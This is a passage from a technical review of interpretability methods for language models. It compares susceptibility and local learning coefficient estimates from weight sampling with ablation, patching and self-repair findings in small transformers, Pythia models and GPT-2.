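The two terms have opposite signs, and the mismatch term is larger when more than two weights lie outside the component. With sixteen heads of one weight each, it is 7.5 times as large. The estimate is then positive for a token that every head helps to predict, although positive values are supposed to indicate suppression. The mismatch term is larger because it is a product of averages, which includes every contribution, while a covariance includes only fluctuations that coincide. This reason also applies to a transformer, but the exact factor does not, because real weights are neither identical nor independent and many hardly matter.

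### The pattern that all heads share

Baker and colleagues arranged the per-token values in a response matrix with one row per token in context and one column per head. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset. The datasets were mostly subsets of the Pile, such as code, legal opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems. The sampler settings resembled those of Wang and colleagues, with nβ = 30, a slightly higher γ of 300, and four chains of 100 draws each.

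They then rescaled every column to the same mean and variance and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer's columns. PCA finds the weighted combination of heads along which the tokens differ most, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The weights in a combination are called loadings.

| | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
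| First layer | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Second layer | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The first component has nearly equal loadings on all heads, so almost all the variation comes from which token is being predicted rather than which head is being measured. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences tend to have positive values in every head, while spaces and the beginnings of words tend to have negative ones. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

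The form of the estimator could also explain the first principal component. The product E_C[φ] E_full[ΔL] is one number per head times one number per token, so it adds the same pattern of tokens to every head's column, and rescaling the columns removes most of the differences in the pattern's size. If this product dominated the estimates, the first principal component would look much as it does, even if the heads' own covariances had little in common.

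The size of the readings supports this explanation. In code, the average susceptibility of head 0:0 to space tokens is −1.49. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and under the local posterior the standard deviation of the loss is at most about √λ/(nβ), where λ is the head's LLC estimate and nβ = 30. Uniform guessing among 5,000 tokens would give a loss of 8.5, so it is generous to assume that disturbing this one head adds 3 to the loss on average. Under that assumption, λ = 3 × 30 = 90 and the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.32. For the covariance term alone to reach −1.49, the loss on a space, relative to the average token, would need a standard deviation of at least 4.7 across the draws, which is implausible for such a common token.

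The mismatch term can easily reach −1.49. It does so if the head's mean excess loss is 0.5 and disturbing the whole network hurts predictions of spaces by 3 less than it hurts predictions of the average token.

The individual tokens also fit this explanation. Among the highest positive values are "ength" after "wavel", "nces" after "differe", and "://" after "http". A trained network predicts such tokens confidently and a badly disturbed one does not, so these predictions should worsen more than most when all the weights move. It would be odd if many heads were instead suppressing continuations that are almost certain. Common tokens such as spaces, commas and "of", which even a damaged network can often guess, have strongly negative values.

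Baker and colleagues report that a token's susceptibility correlates very little with its ordinary loss or with the effect of ablating the head, so the shared pattern cannot just mark the tokens that the trained model predicts well. The heads may also truly share a pattern, since many of them help with the same predictions.

The existing restricted draws could settle the question. Replacing E_full[ΔL] with E_C[ΔL] in the formula leaves only the covariance, which can be computed from those draws. If the first component then shrank sharply and the near-certain word endings turned negative, most of the shared pattern would have come from the full posterior. The replacement would also remove one source of error, because any sampling error in a single estimate of E_full[ΔL] affects every head's column.

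### The induction circuit in the second component

The second component has positive loadings on the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer and on the two induction heads in the second layer. All other heads have negative loadings. Among the tokens, the component contrasts induction patterns (repeated pairs of tokens that rarely occur together in general) with word endings. The heads of the induction circuit have more negative values on induction patterns than the other heads do, as expected if they support those patterns.

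Although this component explains only 0.39% of the variation in the second layer, it accounts for 45% of what remains after the first component. The match is unlikely to be luck, because there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups and the analysis found the right one in the second layer without using labels. The result also held in all four training runs, even though the induction heads are in different places in different runs. Repeating the analysis with ten fresh samples of tokens changed the loadings little.

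The textbook induction circuit has only a previous-token head and an induction head, so counting the current-token head as part of it is a choice, and it makes the match look a little neater.

The mismatch term probably does not invalidate this result, because one part of it, −E_C[φ] E_C[ΔL], differs between heads. For each head, this part is most negative for the tokens whose loss rises most when that head is disturbed. Comparing heads on the same token therefore tends to give the expected sign, even where the shared pattern has raised all the values.

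The claim that the remaining heads suppress induction patterns is less well supported. If disturbing the whole network badly disrupts induction patterns, the mismatch term is positive even for a head unrelated to them. The result would count as suppression only if the covariance term were also positive.

The third component is weaker still. Five heads have positive loadings on it, including the three bracket-matching heads, and closing brackets stand out among its tokens. Baker and colleagues consider this match less clear than the one for induction.

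As a check, they also ran PCA on the readings for whole datasets at many points in training. The shared pattern explained 85.78% of the variation, and the second component (10.76%) contrasted the six multigram heads of the second layer with previous-token head 0:1. The two induction heads stood out in the third component instead. The broad division into induction and multigram heads therefore appears in both arrangements of the data, though its details depend on the arrangement.

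### Tracing a reading back to its tokens

Per-token values can explain why a head reacts unusually to a dataset. On code, head 0:1 has a much more negative susceptibility than head 0:0. Baker and colleagues summed each head's negative values over 163,000 tokens and found a gap of about 60,000 between the two heads. Space tokens occur about 43,000 times in that sample and average −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0, so they account for about 17,000 of the gap, or a little under a third.

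The same token can also have two distinct sets of values, depending on its context. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has positive values on "to" when it is an ordinary word and negative values when it is part of the typesetting command for an arrow. Induction head 1:7 has positive values on a slash inside a web address and negative values on a slash between alternatives, as in "saving/committing". A list of the tokens a head responds to most strongly would not show these differences.

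A head can respond to the text in a dataset even when its reading for that dataset is near zero, because positive and negative values can cancel. For head 0:0 on general web pages, the positive values add up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095. The sums for code are similar in size but cancel less. Web pages make up a large part of the training data, and the susceptibility to the training distribution is zero by definition.

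### What the sampling costs

One set of draws serves any number of datasets, but every component needs its own set. Baker and colleagues estimate the time for one checkpoint as

m × C × ( T + kF )

where m is the number of components, C the number of draws (on the order of 100), T the time of a training step, F the time to compute the loss on a batch without gradients, and k the number of datasets. The single set of draws from the full posterior adds little when there are many components.

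For the 3-million-parameter model, the dataset readings at all checkpoints took about 20 hours on each of ten A100 graphics processors, and the per-token readings took 50 hours on each of sixteen. Baker and colleagues also measured all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models, at one checkpoint per model. This cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000, or $13 per head, for Pythia-1.4B. They expect no fundamental obstacle to measuring models of up to 10 billion parameters, but doubt that PCA alone will find the interesting structure in them.

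### The response matrix during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks the small model's response matrix through training, using the same sampler settings. It combines all sixteen heads into one matrix with 260,000 rows and plots the rows with UMAP, which places tokens with similar values close together.

The map is long and thin because the shared pattern dominates it. The first component explains 98.81% of the variation at step 900, when the model has learned little beyond common pairs of tokens, and 95.19% at the end of training. The map later thickens as induction patterns move away from the other tokens. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads form, the second component's share of the variation among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. This share is calculated from the matrix itself, so the map's distortions do not affect it.

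Putting both layers into one matrix makes the heads harder to tell apart. The second component's loadings are then mostly positive in the first layer and mostly negative in the second, and the heads in the induction circuit stand out only by having the highest loadings within their layer. The loadings separate the heads cleanly by sign only when each layer is analysed alone.

The paper also reports a previously unnoticed structure on the map, a fin formed by spaces, tabs and line breaks that follow many other spacing characters. Tokens further out along the fin have more spacing characters before them, in extreme cases hundreds. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model counts spacing characters. The fin appears in all four training runs, but its early development differs between them.

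A simpler explanation could be that the values change steadily with the model's confidence, since another space becomes more and more likely after a long run of spaces. This could happen even if nothing in the model counts. Comparing spaces that the model predicts with equal confidence after runs of different lengths would help to decide between the explanations. The structure behind the fin also does not obviously belong to a small group of heads. The fin is prominent partly because the tokenizer encodes many spaces as separate tokens.

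### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has about 14 million weights and includes MLP blocks. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of thirteen subsets of the Pile, and looked for groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such groups. A table of next-token probabilities for each context can be split into simpler patterns called modes. Suppose that one kind of context leads to a capitalised word, another to a line break, and a third equally often to either. One mode then describes what the two continuations have in common, and another describes the contrast between them. The ambiguous context does not contribute to the second mode. Susceptibility is linear in the change to the data, so each token's list of values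 is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, minus a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and so similar values. The mismatch term is also linear in the change to the data, so this argument would hold whichever term dominated.

Before clustering, Gordon and colleagues rescaled each column to the same mean and variance, then subtracted each row's average so that every token's values sum to zero across the components. They did this because the pattern common to all components would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. If that pattern comes mainly from E_C[φ] E_full[ΔL], subtracting the row averages also removes most of this product. The clusters are therefore much less affected by the problem than the first principal component is.

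Next they linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They started from random tokens and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to other tokens, setting aside the dense centre of the data as they went. This produced 510 clusters. A language model wrote a label for each, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

Many clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark emphasis fall in separate clusters, as do opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or single-letter variable names after a multiplication sign. Several clusters cover successive parts of a web page's code, from the opening angle bracket through the tag name to the closing tag.

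Gordon and colleagues compared these clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, an established method. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens they checked from that cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of the tokens in other clusters.

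The match shows that the two methods often pick out the same kinds of text, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Each of the three layers searched had 32,768 features, and many clusters consist of a single token in similar contexts, which a feature for that token could match. Grouping the tokens by identity alone and counting the matches would show how much of the 50.8% reflects more than token identity. The features also came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M.

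As another control, Gordon and colleagues tested whether the loss landscape matters by setting nβ to zero, which made the draws plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The first component's share of the variation rose from 71% to 87%, the number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. Letting the loss shape the draws therefore adds real detail, although noise alone produces more than half as many clusters. Noise alone also produces a dominant shared pattern, so that pattern is poor evidence that the method has detected the geometry of the loss.

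The same procedure found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, in five larger models from Pythia-31M to Pythia-1.4B. But the clusters from Pythia-14M remained cohesive when measured with the larger models' susceptibilities. The measurements on Pythia-1.4B took up to five days on 40 H200 processors.

### Whether later work changed the estimator

*Embryology of a Language Model* and Gordon and colleagues both refer to Baker and colleagues for the estimator. The changes Gordon and colleagues list are to the sampler. They rescaled the steps for each weight, lowered nβ from 30 to 3, and took 55 steps between recorded draws. Both papers print the definition as a single covariance, so readers would need to consult the original appendix to learn that one of the covariance's averages comes from a different distribution. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) distinguishes the posterior in the definition,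 which uses the loss over the whole data distribution, from the one in the estimator, which uses a finite sample. This distinction is separate from the issue of which weights are free.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* comes closest to comparing restricted and unrestricted measurements. It studies a transformer that predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles, and it shifts the data toward states with strong collision forces. When only the weights in the attention heads can vary, the susceptibility is positive early in training and turns negative just as the model learns to predict collisions, whereas it stays flat when all the weights can vary.

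The paper reasonably takes the contrast as evidence that the attention heads contribute to the new ability. But its written rule restricts the sampler only for averages that contain the delta function, and the paper does not say how the remaining average is computed. If that average came from the full posterior, the mismatch term would appear in the heads-only measurement but not in the all-weights one, where the two distributions are the same. The contrast could then come partly from the formula.

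### From clusters of tokens to heads

A cluster contains tokens that the model's components respond to in a similar way, but it does not show which component is responsible. The clustering uses only the distances between rows, and those distances stay the same if the columns are rotated, that is, replaced by suitable mixtures of one another. After such a rotation, the columns would no longer correspond to individual heads, but all 510 clusters would be unchanged.

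To learn about heads, a researcher has to go back to the columns and find which components have unusually low or high values on a cluster. Because the row averages have been subtracted, these values show only how a component compares with the others. If all the heads supported a continuation equally, all the values for that continuation would be near zero.

Some of the columns represent components other than attention heads. Gordon and colleagues describe their components as attention heads, but they list 410 for Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads. The other 26 could be its 24 MLP blocks and the two matrices that encode and decode tokens.

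In the small model, the link from tokens to heads is convincing because Wang and colleagues had already identified the induction heads by other means. Gordon and colleagues label their clusters by the text in them and do not assign them to components. One could assign a cluster to the component with the most negative values on it, relative to the other components, and test the match by removing that component. If the component helps predict the tokens in the cluster, the loss on them should rise more than the loss on other tokens.

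## Ablation and patching compared with weight sampling

Removing a component is the obvious way to check a measurement from weight sampling, and several of the results so far depend on this check. However, the two methods can disagree even when both work perfectly, because they change different things by different amounts.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Size of the change | What researchers report |
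|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output | All weights | Usually large | Change in loss or in a logit |
| Patching | A component's output, copied from another run | All weights | Usually large | How much of an effect follows the copied output |
| Path patching | The same output, but only as one later component receives it | All weights, and activations off the chosen route | Usually large | Effect along that route |
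| Component LLC | The component's weights, at random | All other weights | Small in principle; nβ and γ set it | Average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ |
| Susceptibility | The same weights | All other weights | The same | How the rise in loss varies with the loss on chosen text |

Ablation and weight sampling both let a change affect everything downstream. Path patching blocks most of those downstream effects, which is why it could isolate the link from the first-layer heads to bracket-matching head 1:5.

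An ablation score and a component LLC are easy to put in the same units. Dividing an LLC estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 15 at nβ = 30 means that the draws raised the loss by 0.5 on average. In this sense, Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation that replaces the trained weights with a typical draw from the local posterior. The comparison is fair, but the loss limits how much a draw disturbs the weights, so no quadratic direction can contribute more than 1/2 to the estimate. An ablation removes the component's whole output regardless of the damage, so the resulting rise in loss has no such limit.

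### Three cases where the readings disagree

If the loss is L = v² and the trained weight is v = 0, zero ablation changes neither the weight nor the loss. The LLC is still 1/2, the maximum for a single weight. Similarly, when a component must output zero, the data determine its weights precisely even though zero-ablating it does not affect the loss.

The second case is a gate that training has pushed wide open. Let σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which rises from 0 to 1 as v increases, and let L = (σ(v) − 1)² with the trained weight at v = 10. The loss there is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Setting v to zero leaves the gate half open and costs 0.25. At γ = 200, however, a typical draw moves v by only about 0.07, which changes almost nothing. The network needs the gate to be open but does not need v to have any particular large value. (Strictly, v = 10 is not a minimum, since the loss goes on falling as v grows,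 but the slope is negligible.)

This case also shows how much the result of an ablation depends on the replacement. If a researcher replaces the gate's output with zero, instead of setting its weight to zero, the loss rises by 1. If the researcher replaces the output with its average over many inputs, the loss does not change, because the gate is open on every input.

In the third case, each weight is a perfect backup for the other, with L = (1 − a)²(1 − b)² and trained weights a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the loss at 0 as long as the other stays at 1, but setting both to zero raises it to 1. Sampling either weight alone also gives an LLC of 0. When both weights are free, the loss is (uv)², where u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b, so the pair has LLC 1/2.

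The estimates in this table use nβ = 30 and γ = 200, as before.

| Case | Cost of ablation | True LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² at v = 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.115 |
| Open gate at v = 10 | 0.25 | Not defined | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Backup, one part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, both parts | 1 | 1/2 | 0.00075 |

Ablating both parts reveals the backup immediately, but sampling both at these settings barely detects it. Weakening the localization to γ = 1 raises the joint estimate to 0.33. But each weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the draws detect the backup by moving the weights more than half as far as an ablation would.

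A researcher could also combine the methods. Ablating a by setting it to zero leaves a loss of (1 − b)², and sampling b then gives the full 0.115. In a real network, however, b's trained value may no longer be a minimum of the loss after a is ablated.

### Ablation scores for the sixteen heads

Wang and colleagues ablated every head of their two-layer model throughout training and compared the results with the component LLCs. They tried all three kinds of replacement. For resampling ablation, they took a batch of 25 texts and replaced the head's output on each text with its output on a neighbouring one. The ablation score is the resulting rise in loss.

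At the end of training, the resampling scores rank the heads in almost the same order as the component LLCs. This is reassuring about the sampler, since ablation doesn't use SGLD and so can't share its errors. But it also strengthens a less interesting explanation of why heads that memorise more have higher LLCs, which is that the model depends on them more. Ablation needs much less computation if the goal is only to rank the heads of a finished model, since it takes one extra run over the test texts for each head, whereas the LLC took 800 gradient steps.

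The two rankings could have differed. For a quadratic loss, an ablation that shifts the weights by d raises the loss by ½ dᵀHd, which depends on the curvature along d and the size of the shift. The LLC estimate adds up contributions from every direction. Suppose that one head has a single sensitive direction with curvature 100, that another has fifty with curvature 1, and that ablation shifts each head a total distance of 0.1 within its sensitive directions. Ablation then raises the loss by 0.5 for the first head and 0.005 for the second, so the first looks a hundred times as important. The LLC estimates are 0.47 and 3.3, so the second looks seven times as complex. The heads of this small model evidently do not differ so extremely.

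The curves over training show more disagreement. Both methods pick out the previous-token heads and induction head 1:7, whose ablation scores rise in the fourth stage, when induction develops. Three other heads look different under the two methods.

- Head 0:0 has much higher ablation scores than the other first-layer multigram heads for most of training, and joins them only in the fifth stage. This fits its early habit of attending to spaces. Its LLC curve is higher than theirs but has a similar shape, so Wang and colleagues credit ablation with showing the early difference and the LLC with showing what the head would become.
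- Head 0:5, the current-token head, stands out more in the LLC. Its ablation scores do rise from the end of the second stage to a peak in the fourth, most clearly with resampling.
- Head 1:6, the second induction head, also stands out more in the LLC. Its ablation curve differs in shape from those of the multigram heads, but less distinctly than that of 1:7.

The choice of ablation also affected some results. Bracket-matching head 1:3 has a peak at the end of the second stage under zero ablation that neither of the other two replacements reproduces, possibly because zero was an unusual output for that head at that time. Wang and colleagues found that resampling separated the types of head best, but thought the practical differences were small enough to use average outputs in the rest of their work.

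They also criticize ablation because it can be done in many ways, which they take as a sign that it lacks the LLC's theoretical basis. The contrast holds for the exact LLC, which involves no choice of replacement. But the estimated LLC depends on nβ, γ and the step size, and the earlier examples show that changing these can reverse a ranking, just as changing the replacement can.

### Token by token

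The agreement disappears for single tokens, where susceptibilities hardly correlate with ablation effects. Baker and colleagues checked this with zero ablation for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on computer code and mathematics problems. In a passage from a legal opinion, the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 visibly marked repeated sequences, but the changes in loss after ablating that head showed no such pattern.

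Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry information that ablation does not. That information could also be about something other than the head. The mismatch term described earlier reflects what happens when the whole network is disturbed, and if it dominates the susceptibilities, there is no reason to expect them to track the effects of removing one head.

Even without that term, the correlation could be small for a mathematical reason. Suppose that a head has one weight, displaced by v from its trained value, and that the loss on some token is

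ℓ(v) = ℓ₀ + g v + ½ k v²

An ablation that moves the weight by d changes this loss by g d + ½ k d². Now let the head's excess loss be ½ μ v², and let the draws be symmetric around the trained value, with variance s². For Gaussian draws,

Cov( ½ μ v², ℓ(v) ) = ½ μ k s⁴

The slope g no longer appears because draws at v and −v have the same excess loss, so their effects through g cancel. Training brings the average slope over all tokens close to zero, but individual tokens can have large slopes of either sign. Those slopes affect the result of an ablation but, in this approximation, not a susceptibility.

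The spread of a token's loss across the draws does depend on g. A fairer test would therefore compare the absolute size of the ablation effect with the standard deviation of the token's loss over the component-restricted draws. If these two quantities were also unrelated, it would be much harder to argue that the two methods detect the same contribution from the head.

### Self-repair

The perfect backup is an extreme case of self-repair, which happens in real language models. When researchers ablate a component, later components often change their behaviour and make up for part of the loss, so the ablated component looks less important than it was.

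Self-repair is measured by comparing two effects. A component's direct effect on a logit is the contribution its output makes through the residual stream, with no other component responding. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets later components respond. If later components did not respond, the two effects would be the same size, so a smaller total effect indicates self-repair.

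In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the original answer. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

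Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads rather than whole layers, and general text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. On a million tokens of the Pile, many heads in Pythia-1B had some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and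 varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had been helping sometimes improved the prediction.

One cause turned out to be almost accidental. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector, and dividing by the smaller factor S′ amplifies everything that remains. The change in the logit from this alone is

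(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, though no other component has compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this figure as only indicative.

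Another cause is a neuron that normally cancels part of a head's output. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron appears to have repaired the other 0.7.

These findings led Rushing and Nanda to object more generally that an ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce. Training did not optimize the model's response to such combinations, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the scaling factor fixed, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the length of the residual stream most.

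### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair can also hide the component that does the repairing. GPT-2 small, an openly released model with 12 layers, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name, and eight others are known backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that removing the three main heads reduces this lead by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

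Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component when researchers measure activations, derivatives and ablation effects only in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

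The result also depended on which heads Gong and colleagues removed. When they removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance. Their proof does not cover weight sampling, but weight sampling fails on the perfect backup for the same reason, and removing the main component first helps it in the same way.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the repairing components are dormant. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They then varied those neurons gradually from their normal value on a statement to their value on its partner, and measured the contributions of later components.

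Most contributions changed along a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on when the main neuron failed should stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at the two ends and the midpoint predicted the values halfway between to within a median of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. On this account, a component that seems to repair the damage was already opposing the signal that ablation removes.

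Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the 52-to-16 ratio may not hold elsewhere. But the straight lines are good evidence against a switch in this task. The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-copying circuit. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, so the share it explains seems to vary a lot between tasks and models.

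Their scale also makes the complaint about unfamiliar activations more precise. Replacing an activation with zero or an average corresponds to some point on the same line, but which point depends on the data. The ablation may remove the signal, reverse it, or push it beyond what either statement produces. Ablating two components in the same way may therefore affect their signals quite differently.

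Components also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.) In one model, OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened or weakened a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

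This makes it hard to dismiss all compensation as an artefact of ablation. It does not explain every case, though, because GPT-2, where researchers first described backup heads, is one of the two families without the pattern.

### Whether small weight changes avoid the problem

Weight sampling seems to avoid Rushing and Nanda's objection, because it is more likely to draw nearby weights that still predict well. The output of a head with slightly altered weights also still depends on its input, unlike that of a head fixed to a constant output.

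However, small changes do not prevent compensation. If a later component responds in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues found, it cancels the same fraction of a small change as of a large one. Suppose later layers cancel 70% of any change in a component's output. The effect on the logits is then 0.3 times as large, and the curvature of the loss is 0.3² = 0.09 times as large. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction whose curvature would otherwise be 1 contributes 0.0067 to the estimate instead of 0.065. The true LLC is still 1/2, because the compensation is incomplete, but the estimate falls by a factor of about ten.

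If a backup instead switched on only after serious damage, the small changes made in sampling would not trigger it. Sampling would then measure the main component's full effect but miss the backup, while ablation would trigger the backup and underestimate the main component.

Where the loss allows it, a draw can change a head's output as much as an ablation would. Draws in the two-layer model typically move unconstrained weights by about 0.07. A normalised input vector of 256 numbers has a length of about 16, so noise of this size in the value matrix changes each entry of a head's value vector by about 0.07 × 16 = 1.1. If the trained weights are about 1/16 in size, the entries themselves are only about 1.

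The direction of the change also matters. Outputs on real text vary mostly along certain directions, whereas random noise in the weights spreads the output over many others. Rescaling, which can hide damage under ablation, can add to it under weight sampling. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, but noise with no preferred direction lengthens it on average, because the squared length of the noise adds to that of the stream. The network then divides by a larger factor, which shrinks the existing logits.

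Every draw is equivalent to a patch, so a researcher could measure how far the draws stray by recording the component's output under each one and comparing it with the range of its outputs on ordinary text. If most outputs stayed inside that range, the objection would be much weaker. If not, stronger localization would bring the draws closer, but it would also make the estimate depend more on curvature and less on the LLC.

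### Sampling weights against a single feature

*Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, an exploratory study posted on a forum, compares sampling and ablation on features found by a sparse autoencoder, which are smaller than a head. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and the study tests whether the network computes these directions differently from random ones.

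The study lets the model's weights vary and changes the loss, instead of restricting the sampler to one component. For each direction, the loss is the average squared difference between the feature's value under the changed weights and its value under the trained weights. Like the divergence that Ji and colleagues use, this loss always has a minimum at the trained weights. The resulting LLC measures how precisely the earlier layers' weights determine that feature, regardless of how the later layers use it.

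A second version combines sampling with patching. It computes the feature's value under the changed weights, inserts that value into the unchanged model, and measures how much the output probabilities change. The result therefore depends on whether the rest of the model uses the feature.

The test used 500 features and 500 random directions from layer 9 of GPT-2 small. In the first version, the features had higher readings than the random directions, and a single threshold separated the two groups with few errors. The second version also gave higher readings for the features, but the two groups overlapped more.

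One of the ablation measures did about as well as the best LLC. It replaced the component of the activations along a direction with its average value and measured the effect on the output, using only the 16 cases in which that direction was most active. The two measures also tended to agree on which features scored highest, even though the LLC depends on how the network computes a feature and ablation depends on what the network does with it. The study suggests that some autoencoder features may approximate the model's real features better and so score higher on both. Alternatively, the network may devote more of its weights to features that matter more.

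It is less clear what a higher LLC should mean here. One commenter pointed out that a random direction mixes many features, so its value could depend on more of the network than a single feature's does, which could give the random direction the higher LLC. A reply suggested that every direction may pick up similar background influences, and that a real feature adds its own dedicated computation. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known. The same commenter asked for a test on a toy model with a known answer, which would be the natural way to decide between the two views.

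Random directions are also a weak control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, as another commenter noted, and autoencoder features probably favour the directions with more variation. That could affect the estimate even if the true LLCs were equal. Doubling a feature's values quadruples its squared error, which leaves the true LLC unchanged. But at nβ = 30 and γ = 200, it would raise what a weight-space direction with curvature 1 contributes to the estimate from 0.065 to 0.19.

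The sampler's gradients often exploded, so the study replaced the loss with one that grows more slowly away from the minimum. It then tried 32 combinations of settings for each version and chose by hand the ones that gave good-looking curves. A stronger test would fix the settings in advance, rescale all directions so that their activations vary equally, and, as readers suggested in the comments, use averages of several real features as the control. If single features still had higher LLCs than those averages, the difference would be much harder to attribute to the scale of the activations.

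## All heads and MLP blocks of a billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues could compare weight sampling with ablation on only sixteen heads. Ji and colleagues compared them for all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks), on a task whose circuit they had already identified by other methods. Their results also show how strongly a measurement depends on the units in which the weights are expressed.

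### The bracket task and its circuit

The model has to close brackets in artificial strings, which use four types of bracket nested up to 16 deep. Only positions followed by a closing bracket count. The right answer is always the partner of the most recent bracket that is still open.

Pythia-1B is mediocre at predicting the correct closing bracket. Its top prediction is right at about 60% of these positions, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

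Ji and colleagues found a circuit of sixteen heads and ten MLP blocks without sampling weights. They used ablation, path patching and probes, which are linear maps that read a quantity off the residual stream. The first layer encodes each bracket, and eight components in the next five layers track which brackets are open. Later heads look up the type of bracket to close, and late MLP blocks shape the prediction. To test the tracking step, they removed the 24 directions that encode the open brackets from the outputs of those eight components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

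### A sampler that can reject its draws

Instead of the loss, Ji and colleagues used the divergence from the trained model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the closing-bracket positions. The Hessian of this average divergence at the trained weights is the Fisher matrix.

SGLD on the ordinary loss had moved the weights too far, typically by about three times their usual size with nβ = 636, γ = 100 and 160 small steps. None of 48 chains ended with the model's predictions roughly intact, defined as an average divergence of at most 0.02 and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. The gradient steps also fine-tuned the model on the test strings, so the average loss fell below that of the trained model and nearly every estimate was negative. A γ of about 700,000 would have kept the chains close enough, but the loss would then have had almost no effect on the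 draws.

To compare the components of the final model, the researchers therefore used a different sampler, preconditioned Crank–Nicolson. It measures each weight's displacement relative to the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the weights in the same matrix. The localization term alone would give these displacements a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical draw would move a weight by about a tenth of the RMS size. In these units, γ is 1/0.1² = 100 and nβ is 1,000. For each component, the sampler works as follows.

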